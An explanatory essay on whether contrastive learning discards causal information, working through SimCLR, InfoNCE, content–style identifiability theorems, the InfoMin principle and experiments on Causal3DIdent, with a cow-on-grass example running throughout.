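# Does contrastive learning discard causal information? How augmentations shape the invariances a representation keeps

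## What do contrastive learning, invariance and causal information mean?

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network, called an encoder, maps an input such as a photograph to a list of numbers, called a representation. People then use the representation for tasks such as naming the animal in the picture or judging its health. During training, the encoder receives two randomly altered copies of each input and learns to give them similar representations, while keeping them apart from the representations of other inputs. This is useful because photographs are plentiful but labels are expensive, and one encoder trained without labels can serve many tasks that have only a few labelled examples each.

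A weakness of contrastive learning is that whoever chooses the augmentations also chooses what the encoder learns to ignore, usually before knowing what the representation will be used for. Critics therefore argue that the encoder can discard the features that make an animal a cow, or keep features of the meadow behind it, and that the representation then fails when the images change. "Invariance" and "causal" each have more than one meaning in this argument, and the meanings are easy to confuse.

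### One photograph, from pixels to loss

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) presents SimCLR, a method with four parts. We can follow a photograph of a brown cow on grass through them.

Contrastive learning begins with augmentations, which are random alterations to an image. Given a photograph of a cow in a meadow, a program cuts out a random patch, resizes it, perhaps flips it, distorts its colours and blurs it. It then repeats the process on the original photograph with new random settings. Each altered copy is called a view. One view might show the cow's head against greyish green, and the other might show its hindquarters and a strip of meadow turned blue. Two views of the same photograph form a positive pair, and views of two different photographs form a negative pair.

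The encoder $f$ turns each view $\tilde{x}_i$ into a representation $h_i = f(\tilde{x}_i)$, a vector of 2,048 numbers in the standard set-up. A second, much smaller network, the projection head $g$, maps this to a vector $z_i = g(h_i)$ of 128 numbers, and the loss acts on $z$. After training, engineers discard the head and keep the encoder. Chen and colleagues conjecture that discarding the head helps because training pushes $z$ to be the same for both views, so the head can remove information such as an object's colour or orientation, while $h$, which comes before the head, may still hold it. Any claim that "the representation" has lost something should therefore specify whether it concerns $h$ or $z$.

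To find out what information $h$ contains, researchers usually freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its output with labelled examples. They use the probe's accuracy as the measure of the representation.

The loss is older than SimCLR. Researchers were already using it in 2016, and van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, gave it the name InfoNCE. They presented it as a multiple-choice problem: given one item, find its true partner in a set that otherwise holds random draws. In SimCLR's version a batch of $N$ photographs yields $2N$ views, and the loss for the positive pair $(i, j)$ is

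$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ belong to the two views of the cow. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The index $k$ runs over every view in the batch except $i$, so the denominator contains the true partner and $2(N-1)$ negatives, which is 8,190 negatives for a batch of 4,096 photographs. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true partner.

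For example, suppose the two cow views have similarity 0.9 and there are only two negatives, each with similarity 0.1. With $\tau = 0.5$, the fraction is about 0.71 and the loss is about 0.34, so training can still reduce it substantially. With $\tau = 0.1$, the fraction exceeds 0.999 and the loss is almost zero.

Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that the ideal score for a candidate is proportional to how much more likely that candidate is as the true partner than as a random draw. They proved that lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two items, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The bound uses no labels and concerns whatever the two items share, whether or not it is relevant.

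### Alignment and uniformity

Since the logarithm of a fraction is a difference, the loss falls into two parts:

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)}{\tau} + \log \sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)$$

The left part shrinks as the two cow views come together, the right part as $z_i$ moves away from the rest of the batch. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what happens when the number of negatives $M$ grows without limit. Write $u(x)$ for the final vector, scaled to length 1, and $x^+$ for the positive partner of $x$. Once $\log M$ is subtracted, the loss tends to

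$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,x^+)}\big[u(x)^\top u(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\big[e^{u(x^-)^\top u(x)/\tau}\big]\Big]$$

where $x^-$ is an independent random draw from the data. An encoder has perfect alignment if $u(x) = u(x^+)$ for practically every positive pair, and only such encoders minimise the left term. It has perfect uniformity if its outputs spread evenly over the surface of the unit sphere; where encoders of this kind exist, they minimise the right term.

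An encoder can achieve perfect alignment by sending every photograph to the same point, but uniformity rules that solution out. On a finite set of photographs, no encoder can achieve both perfectly, because perfect alignment sends all augmented versions of a photograph to one point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere evenly.

Alignment penalises features that differ between the two views of the cow photograph, such as the exact tint of the coat. Uniformity rewards features that distinguish this photograph from the others, provided both views carry them. These may include the outline of the cow and the texture of the grass, and neither term gives the outline priority over the grass.

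### Content, style and intervention

A preference for the outline has to come from a model of how photographs and labels arise. The usual tool is a structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations that each produce one variable from its direct causes and independent noise. Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, drew one for this setting. Two hidden variables, content $C$ and style $S$, produce the input $X$, and only $C$ influences the label $Y$. In their example of telling dogs from giraffes, the parts of the animals are content, while style covers background, lighting and the camera lens. For the cow one can write

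$$C := U_C, \qquad S := f_S(C, U_S), \qquad X := f_X(C, S), \qquad Y := f_Y(C, U_Y)$$

where the $U$ terms are the noise. Mitrovic and colleagues leave $C$ out of the equation for $S$, because they assume that content and style are independent. That will not do for cows. If animal and background were independent, grass would reveal nothing about cows and nobody would worry about it. The equations above instead follow von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, who let content influence style.

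An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others as they are. For example, do($S$ = beach) replaces the equation for $S$ with $S :=$ beach. The model then generates the same mix of animals as before, with the same labels, but all of them on sand. Picking the beach photographs out of an existing collection is a different operation, because it can change the mix of animals. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes cows that stand in green pastures 80% of the time in one set of pictures and 90% in another. Suppose that camels make up the other half of each set, and that 20% of the camels in the first set and 10% in the second stand on grass. Then 80% of the grassy photographs in the first set show a cow. Under do($S$ = grass), which puts every animal on grass, the share of cows is still one half.

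In this model the label, given the content, does not react to interventions on style:

$$p^{do(S=s)}(Y \mid C) = p^{do(S=s')}(Y \mid C) \quad \text{for all } s, s'$$

The same language describes distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. In the survey *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) treat a test set of cows in unfamiliar places as the result of interventions on the background. They add that this interpretation is only as reliable as the assumed SCM, much of which nobody can verify from the data.

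Mitrovic and colleagues assume that content is what matters to the label. Von Kügelgen and colleagues instead define content as whatever the augmentations always leave fixed, and style as whatever they may change. Their definition is more useful because it requires no label. It also lets us use separate terms for how a factor relates to the label. A causal factor is a latent factor that influences the label, while a spurious factor is associated with the label in the training data but does not influence it.

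Under these definitions, saying that only $C$ influences $Y$ makes the strong assumption that the augmentations leave every causal factor unchanged. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that contrastive training isolates content under further conditions, but this helps predict the cow's label only if the label depends on content.

### Causal for which task?

A factor is causal only with respect to some label. If the label is "cow" or "camel", body shape is a causal factor and grass is not. An ecologist judging whether the pasture is overgrazed needs information about the grass rather than the cow, and a breeder may care about coat colour. All three tasks might use the same encoder, trained without any of their labels. Whether contrastive learning discards causal information therefore depends on the task and the augmentations.

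Discarding style is not always wise, either. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that style may correlate with the label, in which case keeping it can improve predictions as long as the correlation lasts.

Whether an image causes its label also depends on how the label was produced. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which two students disagree over whether image features cause labels. When an annotator labels a picture after looking at it, the visible shape does cause the label. But an X-ray may be labeled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient, and the image did not cause that result. In the SCM above, $C$ influences both picture and label, which avoids the dispute but makes the cause a variable that no one observes.

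### Three properties that share a name

Papers on this subject use "invariance" to describe either a representation or its relation to the label. They often treat either kind of invariance as a sign of causation.

*Augmentation invariance* means that the representation does not change when the input is augmented: $f(t(x)) = f(t'(x))$ for any two augmentations $t$ and $t'$. This property does not involve labels, and alignment encourages it in $z$.

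*Invariant prediction* means that the relation between representation and label is the same across environments, which are datasets gathered under different conditions. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) used this idea to find causes in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Their method assumes that the distribution of the label, given all its direct causes, stays the same in every environment, as long as no environment interferes with the label itself. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, which applies the idea to learned representations by looking for one on which a single classifier is optimal in all training environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out that a predictor that is invariant over whole populations may not look invariant in finite samples.

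*Causal influence* means that the feature is a cause of the label, so that some intervention on the feature would change the label.

A toy model from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how invariant prediction can identify a cause. Let $X_1$ have variance $\sigma^2$, which differs between environments, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. Least-squares regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. Regression on both variables gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. These weights are about 0.09 and 0.91 when $\sigma^2 = 10$, and about 0.05 and 0.95 when $\sigma^2 = 20$. In both environments $X_2$ predicts $Y$ much better than $X_1$ does, and only the change in its weight between environments shows that it is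 spurious.

Causal influence and invariant prediction coincide in this example, but they don't have to. The cow example can show that none of the three properties guarantees another.

A representation that records only the texture of the ground has augmentation invariance with respect to flips and colour changes, because they do not alter it. It fails invariant prediction, because the share of cows among grassy photographs is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. The ground texture also has no causal influence on which animal is present, since putting grass under a camel does not change the animal.

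If the task is instead to tell brown cattle from black, coat colour causes the label and predicts it equally well in every country, but colour distortion changes it from one view to the next. This is a case of causal influence and invariant prediction without augmentation invariance.

A feature can predict the label in the same way in every environment without causally influencing it, if the environments do not differ enough. For example, if cows stand on grass 80% of the time and camels 20% of the time in every country in the training data, the texture of the ground passes the invariance test. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of variables can pass in such cases. Arjovsky and colleagues write that "not all invariances are interesting", and even an empty representation passes if cows are equally common in every country.

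In the remaining case, a feature causally influences the label but does not predict it invariantly. Suppose annotators write "dairy cow" whenever they see both the outline of cattle and an udder. The outline is then a cause of the label. On its own, it predicts the label much better where nearly all the cattle are dairy cows than where half are bulls. The guarantee from Peters and colleagues covers the complete set of direct causes and can fail if any is left out, as the udder is here.

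### Three ways to fail on the beach

Suppose a linear probe is trained on the usual photographs of cows in pastures and camels in deserts, then labels a cow on a beach a camel. In making their charge, the critics conflate three explanations for this error.

In *loss by augmentation*, a causal factor disappears from the representation because the augmentations vary or destroy it. Crops too tight to show the cow's outline could remove information about its shape, and colour distortion could remove the coat colour that the breeder needs. In such cases alignment is working as intended, but the factor it discards turns out to be needed.

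In *feature suppression*, both views contain the causal factor, but the encoder leaves it out because other features are enough to achieve a low loss. Chen and colleagues describe how this could happen. Crops from one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so a network might match them by their colour histograms and have little reason to learn shape. They distort the colours to prevent this, but the distortion may also lead the encoder to discard the coat colour the breeder needs.

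In *spurious retention*, a spurious factor stays in the representation because the augmentations never change it. The texture of grass is a likely example. The encoder need not have discarded any causal information. Both the cow's outline and the grass texture may be present in $h$, and the error arises when the probe, trained on images of cows in pastures, relies on the grass.

The diagnosis matters because the remedies conflict. Loss by augmentation calls for milder augmentations and spurious retention for harsher ones, while feature suppression requires making the easy features insufficient. One way to tell these failures apart is to retrain the probe on photographs in which cows and camels appear equally often on grass and on sand. If the probe now recognises the cow on the beach, the outline was in the representation and the fault was spurious retention. If it still fails, the outline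 is probably missing, and the next thing to check is whether the augmentations had altered it. The outline could still be there because, as van den Oord and colleagues caution, an encoder may hold information in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

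## What decides which information the encoder keeps?

Alignment and uniformity should lead the encoder to discard what the augmentations change and keep what they leave alone. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved this in 2021 under strict conditions that real augmentations only partly meet. A toy example with two bits shows the mechanism before the mathematics.

### Two bits, shape and colour

In a simple example, half the pictures show a cow and half show a camel. Each animal is black or tan, and the pictures differ in no other way. Nine in ten cows are black and nine in ten camels are tan, so colour agrees with shape 90% of the time. The downstream task is to name the animal, so shape is the causal factor and colour is a spurious one.

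Suppose that training considers only codes that are the same for both views, and picks the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a code is. A fair coin flip has one bit and a biased coin has less. Shape has one bit. Once we know the shape, colour adds

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

If the augmentations change neither property, a code with room for two bits holds all 1.469 bits of information, but a code with room for only one bit must leave some out. To hold a full bit, it must divide the pictures into two equally common groups. It can do that in exactly two ways, by separating cows from camels or black animals from tan ones. The two codes score the same, and without labels nothing in the training favours the one that separates cows from camels.

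If the augmentation recolours the animal at random, a black cow and a tan cow can be two views of the same picture. They must then share a code, so the encoder can keep only the shape. The code holds one bit of information, even if it has room for more. If the augmentation instead redraws the shape at random, the encoder can keep only the colour, for the same reason.

A classifier trained on a colour-only code learns to call black animals cows. Its accuracy depends on whether colour and shape still go together where people use it:

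| What the augmentation changes | Room in the code | What survives | Accuracy if colour agrees with shape 90% / 50% / 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | two bits | shape and colour | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Nothing | one bit | shape, or equally well colour | 100% / 100% / 100%, or 90% / 50% / 10% |
| Colour | one or two bits | shape | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Shape | one or two bits | colour | 90% / 50% / 10% |

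The last row shows loss caused by augmentation alone. An encoder that has lost the shape entirely still supports 90% accuracy on data like the training data, so an ordinary test set is a poor way to detect the loss. The one-bit code that happens to encode colour gives the same three figures, but it loses the shape through feature suppression, since no augmentation altered the shape.

### The theorem

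The two-bit case is only an analogy for the theorem, which concerns continuous quantities. Suppose that a photograph arises from $n_c$ content variables $c$ and $n_s$ style variables $s$ through a rendering function, $x = f_X(c, s)$. An augmentation keeps $c$, changes a random selection of the style variables, and renders the result, $\tilde{x} = f_X(c, \tilde{s})$. Let $g$ now stand for the whole network, from the image to the output on which the loss acts, and let that output consist of $n_c$ numbers between 0 and 1. Von Kügelgen and colleagues study the loss

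$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|^2 - H(g(x))$$

The left term is alignment. $H$ is differential entropy, which is entropy for continuous quantities. It is highest when the outputs spread evenly over their range, so it serves as the uniformity term. InfoNCE approximates this loss when similarity is measured by squared distance, the temperature is 1 and there are very many negatives.

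According to the theorem, any smooth $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}$ has the form $g(x) = h(c)$, where $h$ is invertible. The encoder's output therefore depends only on the content variables, and every one of them can be recovered from it. But $h$ can be arbitrarily complicated, so the theorem does not guarantee that the cow's outline has its own coordinate, or even that a linear probe can find it.

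### Why it holds

The first step of the proof is to determine whether any network can reach a loss of zero, the lowest conceivable value. The loss cannot be negative because the alignment term is at least zero and the entropy subtracted from it is at most zero. Differential entropy on the unit cube reaches its maximum of zero when the distribution is uniform.

One does. Because $f_X$ is invertible, some function recovers $c$ from the image. Replace the first content variable by its percentile, the second by its percentile among cases with the same value of the first, and so on:

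$$d_i(c) = P(C_i \le c_i \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1})$$

Percentiles are evenly spread by construction, so these numbers fill the cube evenly. They depend only on content, so they are the same for both views. A network that computes them has a loss of exactly zero.

Every other minimiser must then also have a loss of zero. Neither term can offset a shortfall in the other, so every minimiser spreads its outputs evenly and, with probability one, gives two views of a photograph the same output.

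The output of such a minimiser can depend only on content, not style. Suppose instead that, for some photograph, the output rose even slightly with brightness. Because all the functions involved are smooth, it would keep rising over a small interval of brightness, both for that photograph and for all sufficiently similar ones. The augmentations sometimes change brightness and can move it to any nearby value, so with positive probability they would produce two views whose brightness differed within that interval. The outputs for those views would also differ, which contradicts perfect alignment.

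We still have to show that $h$ never merges two different values of the content. Take a single content variable, evenly spread between 0 and 1. A continuous function that merges two values has to change direction somewhere, for instance by rising and then falling. If the function is smooth, it is flat at the turning point, so it maps nearby inputs to nearly the same output and the output's density grows without limit there. An evenly spread output has constant density, so $h$ never changes direction. This argument requires smoothness. A tent-shaped function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and falls in a straight line back to 0 also has an evenly spread output, yet it merges nearly all its inputs in pairs. For several content variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues rely on a general result by Zimmermann and colleagues.

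The entropy term thus serves only to stop the network from discarding content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that aligning the first $n_c$ coordinates is enough if the network is invertible, since it then cannot discard anything, but the encoders in common use are not invertible.

### Where photographs break the assumptions

The proof used the invertibility of $f_X$ twice. Invertibility requires that all of an image's latent factors be recoverable from the image. A photograph of a cow behind a barn does not show the cow's outline, and a tight crop of its flank may not either.

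The proof also required each style variable to have some chance of changing and to be able to move to any nearby value. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that image augmentations tend to change several factors in a correlated way, which may violate this requirement. For example, if an augmentation always raised brightness and contrast by the same amount, the difference between them would be the same in both views. An encoder could then keep that difference, even though neither brightness nor contrast is content.

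Augmented images can also fall outside the range of the rendering function. Von Kügelgen and colleagues built a set of computer-generated pictures in which each object's colour varies only in hue, whereas standard colour distortion varies colour along roughly three dimensions. Images distorted this way may share regularities that the original pictures never had, and the encoder may store those instead of the content people care about. In experiments on these pictures, encoders trained with a single type of augmentation often lost the object's class, which should have counted as content.

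The theorem also differs from practice in more familiar ways. It treats all latent factors as continuous, but species is discrete. It describes the best possible network trained on unlimited data, while engineers train on finite batches and stop at whatever solution they reach. It also assumes that the output has exactly as many dimensions as there are content variables. Nobody knows that number for photographs, and SimCLR's 128 output dimensions are an engineering choice.

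### What the simulation found

To test the theorem where its assumptions hold, von Kügelgen and colleagues drew five content and five style variables from normal distributions and mixed them with a fixed random neural network. They trained a second network, with five output dimensions, on pairs of mixed vectors using InfoNCE and batches of 6,144. They then tried to predict the original variables from its output with a flexible nonlinear regression, and scored the predictions by $R^2$, the share of a variable's variation that the prediction accounts for.

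| How the data arose | $R^2$ for content | $R^2$ for style |
|---|---|---|
| All variables independent; every style variable changes between views | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| All variables independent; each style variable changes with probability 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| As above, with correlations inside the content block and inside the style block | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| As above, and style also depends on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

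The encoder keeps content in every row, as the theorem predicts. The scores in the style column seem to contradict the theorem, because we might expect an output that contains only content to score near zero on style, even in the last row.

Most of the 0.80 is consistent with an encoder that keeps only content. In the last row, each style variable is a linear function of the content plus noise, so a regression given a perfect copy of the content and nothing else can predict much of the style. "Only content" means that the output does not change with style when content stays fixed, but the output can still be informative about style.

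Style does not depend on content in the third row, so the 0.37 there needs another explanation. Correlated content variables share some of the same information, and von Kügelgen and colleagues found that three output dimensions were enough to capture nearly all of it. The network had five, and it used the spare capacity to encode style.

The entropy term encourages the encoder to use spare output dimensions for style. If the output has seven dimensions and the content only five, an output that depends on content alone lies on a five-dimensional surface inside a seven-dimensional cube, so its differential entropy is minus infinity. Encoding a little style thickens this surface, which improves the loss even though alignment gets slightly worse. InfoNCE estimates entropy from a finite batch, so its penalty is finite, but it also favors encoding some style. If the output has too few dimensions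 for the content, the network learns a compressed mixture of the content variables. With a single output dimension, the $R^2$ for content was about 0.2 when the variables were independent and about 0.4 when they were correlated.

These results make the cow-on-the-beach example harder to diagnose. Suppose a probe can predict "grass" from a representation. The encoder may have stored the texture of the ground, which would be spurious retention, or only the outline of the cow, which is a good predictor of grass. Photographs of cows on sand can distinguish the two cases. If the probe still predicts grass, it was probably relying on the cow's outline.

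### Content that is only roughly the same

The division into factors that never change and factors that may change is itself an idealisation. A random crop can alter the apparent size of an animal a great deal and its apparent pose only slightly. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, therefore let every latent factor vary, each by its own amount. In their model the latent vector $z^+$ of the partner view has density

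$$p(z^+ \mid z) \propto e^{-(z^+ - z)^\top \Lambda\, (z^+ - z)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix with one positive entry for each factor. A large entry means that the factor hardly moves between views. They modified InfoNCE so that it learns its own weight for each direction when it measures distance, and proved that the modified loss, AnInfoNCE, recovers all the factors, including the unstable ones. The only ambiguity left is a rotation or reflection among factors with equal entries.

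Ordinary InfoNCE did much worse in their experiments. In a synthetic test with ten factors, half of which varied more than the rest, its output predicted the more variable half with an $R^2$ of about zero, even though each view still carried information about the values of those factors in the other. So an encoder may discard a causal factor that changes only partly between views, if that factor changes more than the others do.

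The encoder recovered more of the lost factors but became less accurate at classifying objects. Rusak and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested whether a linear probe could tell if an image had been changed, for example in brightness or hue. Guessing scores 50%. AnInfoNCE raised the probe's average accuracy from 57.7% to 80.5%, but classification accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.4%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, the probe's average rose from 74.4% to 79.3% and classification accuracy fell from 68.2% to 59.0%. This trade-off disappeared when the researchers generated views by changing the latent factors directly, as the theorem assumes. They attribute the trade-off to the standard augmentations, which in combination do not produce the bell-shaped variation in the formula.

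A related difficulty arises when the views are successive frames of a video. The cow takes a step, so her position in one frame predicts her position in the next, but not exactly. Under the 2021 theorem a factor that can change in this way counts as style. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance*, draw the line elsewhere. They treat as nuisance only what the context does not help to predict once the signal is known, such as sensor noise that is fresh in each frame. The position of the cow is then part of the signal $s$, despite its randomness. For normally distributed signals they prove that

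$$s = Az + b$$

for some matrix $A$ and vector $b$, where $z$ is the learned representation. A linear probe can therefore read the signal, which the contorted $h$ of the earlier theorem did not guarantee. They attribute this to a division of labour inside the objective. Maximising mutual information between the representation and its context ensures that nothing predictable gets lost, and fitting the representations to a simple probability model determines how the encoder arranges it.

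This result rests on the strong assumption that training reaches an optimum at which the model fits perfectly and the encoder keeps all the predictable information. How closely training approaches that optimum depends on how it estimates entropy. In simulations with a 20-dimensional signal, the best estimator gave an $R^2$ of 0.99, while kernel density estimation, which Mikulasch and Zenke relate to SimCLR, gave 0.44. Here too, the encoder can put nuisance information in spare dimensions, although the signal stays in its own linear subspace.

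Other recent theorems relax different conditions. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) shows that methods without negatives also recover the latent factors up to a linear map and a shift, provided they maximise the same kind of objective. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) uses data from several domains to separate content from style, if the styles differ enough between domains. It does not require the latent factors to be statistically independent.

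All of these guarantees depend on how the views were produced. An engineer who designs augmentations can try to satisfy the conditions. But when the views are already given, as with recordings from two sensors, the conditions are hypotheses about the data, and *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) warns that they have to be justified case by case.

### How much should two views share?

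If the augmentations decide what survives, the practical problem is to choose them. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, proposed a rule that they called the InfoMin principle: the two views should share as little information as possible while each keeps everything relevant to the task. Write $I(a;b)$ for the mutual information between $a$ and $b$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the views, and $y$ for the label. The best views then solve

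$$\min_{v_1, v_2} I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)$$

Tian and colleagues prove that the representation is optimal for the task if the views share exactly the information that the image holds about the label, and the encoder keeps all of that shared information and nothing more. If the views share less, the representation must lack something relevant. If they share more, it contains irrelevant detail that can make a classifier generalise worse.

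In several experiments, researchers found that accuracy was highest when the two views shared an intermediate amount of information. In one, they cut two patches of 64 by 64 pixels from the same photograph and varied the distance between them. Patches share less information the farther apart they are. The accuracy of a linear probe rose with distance and then fell, peaking at an offset of 128 pixels. On ImageNet, accuracy also rose and then fell as they made the crops or the colour distortion stronger.

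The amount of shared information is only half of the rule. In the two-bit example, the picture holds one bit of information about the label. Views with random colour share one bit, the shape. Views with random shape also share one bit, the colour, but it carries only 0.531 bits about the animal. The two augmentations are equally good by the amount of shared information and differ only in whether they meet the constraint, which can't be checked without knowing the label.

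Tian and colleagues demonstrated this dependence on the task with videos of handwritten digits drifting across a photographic background. One view was a series of past frames. The other was a single image built to share only one factor with a later frame: the digit's identity, its position, or the background. They then trained linear probes to predict each factor. Guessing gives a 90% error rate for digit and for background, since each has ten classes.

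| What the views share | Error on digit | Error on background | Error in locating the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 pixels |

Each encoder does best on the factor its views shared and is usually close to guessing on the other classification tasks. But an encoder whose views shared only the position still kept some information about the digit. When the views shared all three factors, the error on the digit was 88.8%, so sharing a factor is not always enough to preserve it.

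Tian and colleagues trained a network to find the views itself, by transforming the colours of an image and splitting the result into two views that shared as little information as possible. Without labels, the network usually removed too much information, and the results varied widely from run to run. They then added 5,000 labelled images to the 100,000 unlabelled ones so that the network could also preserve information relevant to the labels. Accuracy on the ten-class STL-10 photographs reached 86.0%, compared with 82.4% without labels and 81.5% from splitting the original red, green and blue channels.

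### Why augmentations can be too weak

By the theorem, the encoder would keep nearly everything if we used the mildest augmentations available to avoid losing causal information. But the information it kept wouldn't necessarily be usable.

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, construct an extreme case in which an encoder gives all views of a photograph the same output and scatters the outputs of different photographs at random over the sphere. Alignment and uniformity are then as good as they can be. But if the photographs fall into $K$ equally common classes, a cow photograph's neighbours are as likely to show camels as cows, and with many photographs a linear classifier's accuracy is barely above $1/K$, the rate for guessing. Each output still identifies its photograph, and therefore the animal in it, but a linear probe cannot use that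 information when the outputs are arranged at random.

Stronger augmentations help because they make different photographs look alike. Tight crops of two different cars may both show a tyre. Alignment pulls the outputs for both cars towards the output for the tyre, so the cars end up close together even though they were never presented as a pair. Zhang and colleagues describe this with a graph in which each photograph is a point, and a line joins two photographs if some augmentation of one coincides with some augmentation of the other. If a chain of such lines connects all the cars, alignment draws the whole class together.

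They turn the argument into a bound on the loss of a classifier that compares each output with the average output of every class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + 2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{\alpha} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Both losses average over classes and negatives instead of summing, so that their scales match. $M$ is the number of negatives and $e$ is about 2.718. The distance between the outputs of two positive views is at most $\varepsilon$, and $D$ is the radius of the largest class in the graph, roughly the number of steps from its centre to its edge. Small mismatches add up along a chain, so $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by $D$. The probability that two positive views belong to different classes is at most $\alpha$.

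Stronger augmentations create more lines and shorten the chains, which reduces $D$. Beyond some point, they also erase the differences between classes, which increases $\alpha$. If augmentations are so weak that some members of a class connect to nothing, $D$ is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues varied only the size of the random crops. Accuracy was 25% when crops kept at least 99% of the image, 75% when they kept between 8% and 100%, and 29% when they kept 1% to 3%. The researchers also linked images whose views appeared to overlap, judging by the views' similarity in a pretrained representation. With crops of 8% to 100%, 96.4% of the links joined images of the same class, while with crops of 1% to 3%, 87.6% joined images of different classes.

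The theory also explains why engineers use crops and colour distortions instead of adding random noise to the pixels. Crops and colour distortions can make two photographs of cars coincide while leaving each car recognisable. Images have so many dimensions that noise strong enough to do the same would make the cars unrecognisable.

Contrastive training brings photographs together based on what their random crops show. Crops of cows' heads connect photographs of different cows, while crops of bare grass connect a photograph of a cow to photographs of horses, sheep or camels in fields.

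## What do common augmentations remove in practice?

It is hard to tell what an encoder trained on photographs has lost, because photographs do not come with a list of the factors that produced them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes in which the value of every factor is known, and tried to recover each factor from the output of a contrastive encoder.

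### Seven objects under a spotlight

Each scene contains a teapot, a hare, a dragon, a cow, an armadillo, a horse or a head, above a coloured floor and under a coloured spotlight. Ten numbers describe the rest of the scene: three for the object's position, three for its rotation, one for the spotlight's position, and three for the hues of the object, the floor and the spotlight. Some of these numbers depend on the object's class. Each class has its own typical rotation, and hares tend to be close in colour to their surroundings, as Arctic hares are.

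The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, with InfoNCE and an output of eight numbers. They then predicted the class from this output with a linear classifier, and the other factors with a flexible nonlinear regression. The table gives accuracy for class, where guessing would score 0.14, and $R^2$ for the other factors. For the last three rows, they changed the factors themselves and rendered the scene again instead of editing the finished picture.

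| How the two views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Floor hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation of the picture | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
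| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| New hues, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| New positions, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| New rotations, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.28 |

Colour distortion removes the hues from the representation and cropping removes the positions, as expected. Rotating the picture also moves the object within it, so the encoder loses position along with rotation. But each of these augmentations, used alone, also unintentionally removes much or all of the class information. The encoder always kept the class when the researchers changed the factors directly instead of augmenting the images.

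Dependence between the factors raises some of the scores, as it did in the researchers' simulation. The distributions they used imply that class alone accounts for 28% of the variation in rotation and about 30% of the variation in object hue, so a score near 0.3 in either column is not evidence that the encoder kept anything beyond the class.

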